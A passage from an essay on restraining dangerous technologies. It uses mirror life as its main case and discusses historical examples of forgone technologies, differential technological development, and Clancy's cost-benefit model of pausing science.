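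Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, objects for a different reason. He considers mirror organisms far beyond present science and opposes a broad moratorium on early research that might produce medicines. This objection is stronger, because a ban does more harm the more useful work it prevents. Researchers disagree in particular about complex components that could help manufacture medicines but would also bring mirror life closer.

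Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38, told BBC Science Focus that the line should not be drawn just before the final bad outcome, because a small breach would put the world at risk. Gérard Escher, in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), argues for a few clear, narrow red lines instead of a sweeping global framework. The two views are compatible if the lines are narrow and drawn early.

### What institutions have decided

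In February 2025, after a meeting at Asilomar in California, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. Also in 2025, Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings. UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large funders have said they will not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe.

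These steps rely on cooperation. In July 2026, legal measures were still under discussion, including a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention and limits on the mirror DNA that companies may make and sell. Withholding funding works well against a $500 million project that needs many specialists and has no customers, but it would work less well if the price fell to a few million dollars.

### Technologies that people have held back

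The research group AI Impacts has collected cases in which people gave up a valuable technology because it might harm others, or for ethical reasons. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated.

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) | Large countries and global organisations | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups to early experiments |
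| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local opposition that became national, and accidents |
| Trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards answer for harm in a trial but not for harm from delay |

The list shows that people don't always pursue a technology that would bring large benefits. It doesn't show how often restraint works, because AI Impacts was looking for cases where it did. Restraint was incomplete for nuclear power, which Italy and Germany gave up but other countries kept. Holding a technology back can also be a mistake, and if the estimate for vaccine trials is even roughly right, caution led to many deaths.

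A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* doubts that nuclear power is a good guide to AI. A developer can train and release an AI system within a year and recover the cost a few years later, so governments will find the benefits of AI harder to give up than those of nuclear power.

Restraint has also failed. The international ban on biological weapons dates from the 1970s, but the Soviet Union went on developing them in secret, and South Africa did so in the 1980s. In 2015 a UNESCO committee advised against changes to the human genome that children would inherit (UN News, 2015). Three years later a Chinese researcher announced that he had genetically modified twin babies. This took the world by surprise, according to *UN Biodiversity Convention Agrees On Precautionary Approach To Synthetic Biology* (Saez, 2018).

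The harm from a breach matters as much as how often breaches occur. A rule against editing embryos can still do a lot of good after one scientist breaks it. With a self-replicating organism, one breach could cause the whole disaster, so the record of mostly successful bans is less comforting.

### Speeding up protection

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. In *Preparing for Launch*, Fist, Burga and Hwang apply the idea to AI, arguing that the order in which new abilities arrive matters and that the United States should speed up beneficial and defensive uses.

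Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and the defence against it in 15, with a 2 per cent yearly chance of disaster in between.

| Policy | Years without a defence | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change nothing | 5 | 10% |
| Bring both forward by a fifth | 4 | 8% |
| Bring the defence forward by 3 years | 2 | 4% |
| Delay the dangerous technology by 5 years | 0 | None |

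Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster progress in everything can sometimes be safer, and the second row shows why. Changing the order of that progress helps more, if anyone can do it.

The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in a 1955 essay that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together "to separate the lions from the lambs" (quoted in Clancy, 2024, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*). He thought that secrecy might keep military science apart from open science for five years, and that any division into useful and harmful subjects would break down within ten. Clancy replies that several years of separation could be very valuable if AI that transforms society arrives soon.

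In mirror biology, useful work is easier to separate from dangerous work than in most fields. Oehm points out that the danger comes from mirror bacteria, which aren't very useful, while mirror molecules are useful and not very dangerous. Researchers can study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules without making an organism. They can also work on detection, and *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports a possible method. But Adamala and colleagues expect defences to give only limited or local protection, so delaying mirror life matters more than preparing defences against it.

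### What slowing all of science would cost

If nobody can separate the dangerous research from the rest, the only way left to gain time is to slow science as a whole. Clancy's paper is mainly about whether speeding science up is worthwhile, but the same comparison of benefits and dangers applies in reverse to a pause, which would postpone both.

Clancy assumes that advances in biology will at some point enable many more people to engineer deadly viruses, and that the yearly risk will then jump. Faster science brings that jump sooner, along with higher incomes and better health. Clancy leaves dangers from AI out of the calculation because companies outside the academic system drive AI progress.

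In Clancy's preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If there is no risk of ending civilisation, the benefits of science outweigh the harm as long as the new dangers add less than about 0.15 percentage points to the yearly death rate. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 12 million extra deaths a year. The forecasts Clancy uses are far lower, so on these assumptions a general pause would do more harm than good.

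The forecasts come from a tournament in which 170 people debated long-term risks. About half were subject experts, and the others were superforecasters, people with a strong record in short-term forecasting contests. The median expert saw about a 10 per cent chance that an engineered germ would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within some five-year period by 2100. The median superforecaster put the chance at 4 per cent.

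The experts and superforecasters disagree much more about extinction. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. Whether to build the technology then depends on how much we value the future. If we value it at 100 years of present welfare, an extra 0.01 per cent chance of extinction is as bad as losing 1 per cent of one year's welfare. If we value it at 10,000 years, the same chance is as bad as losing a whole year's welfare.

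In one version of the model, the experts' figures imply that science should not be sped up if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. The superforecasters' figures make that threshold vastly higher. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but their record is in short-term questions, which gives little support to a forecast about extinction. All the forecasts also predate the warning about mirror life.

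The return of 70 to 1 is also an average over all of science. A general pause would stop work on vaccines and better detection along with the dangerous research, whereas a ban on mirror bacteria would sacrifice almost no benefits. So even someone who accepts the experts' forecasts should try narrow bans first, and consider a general pause only if the dangerous research proves impossible to single out.
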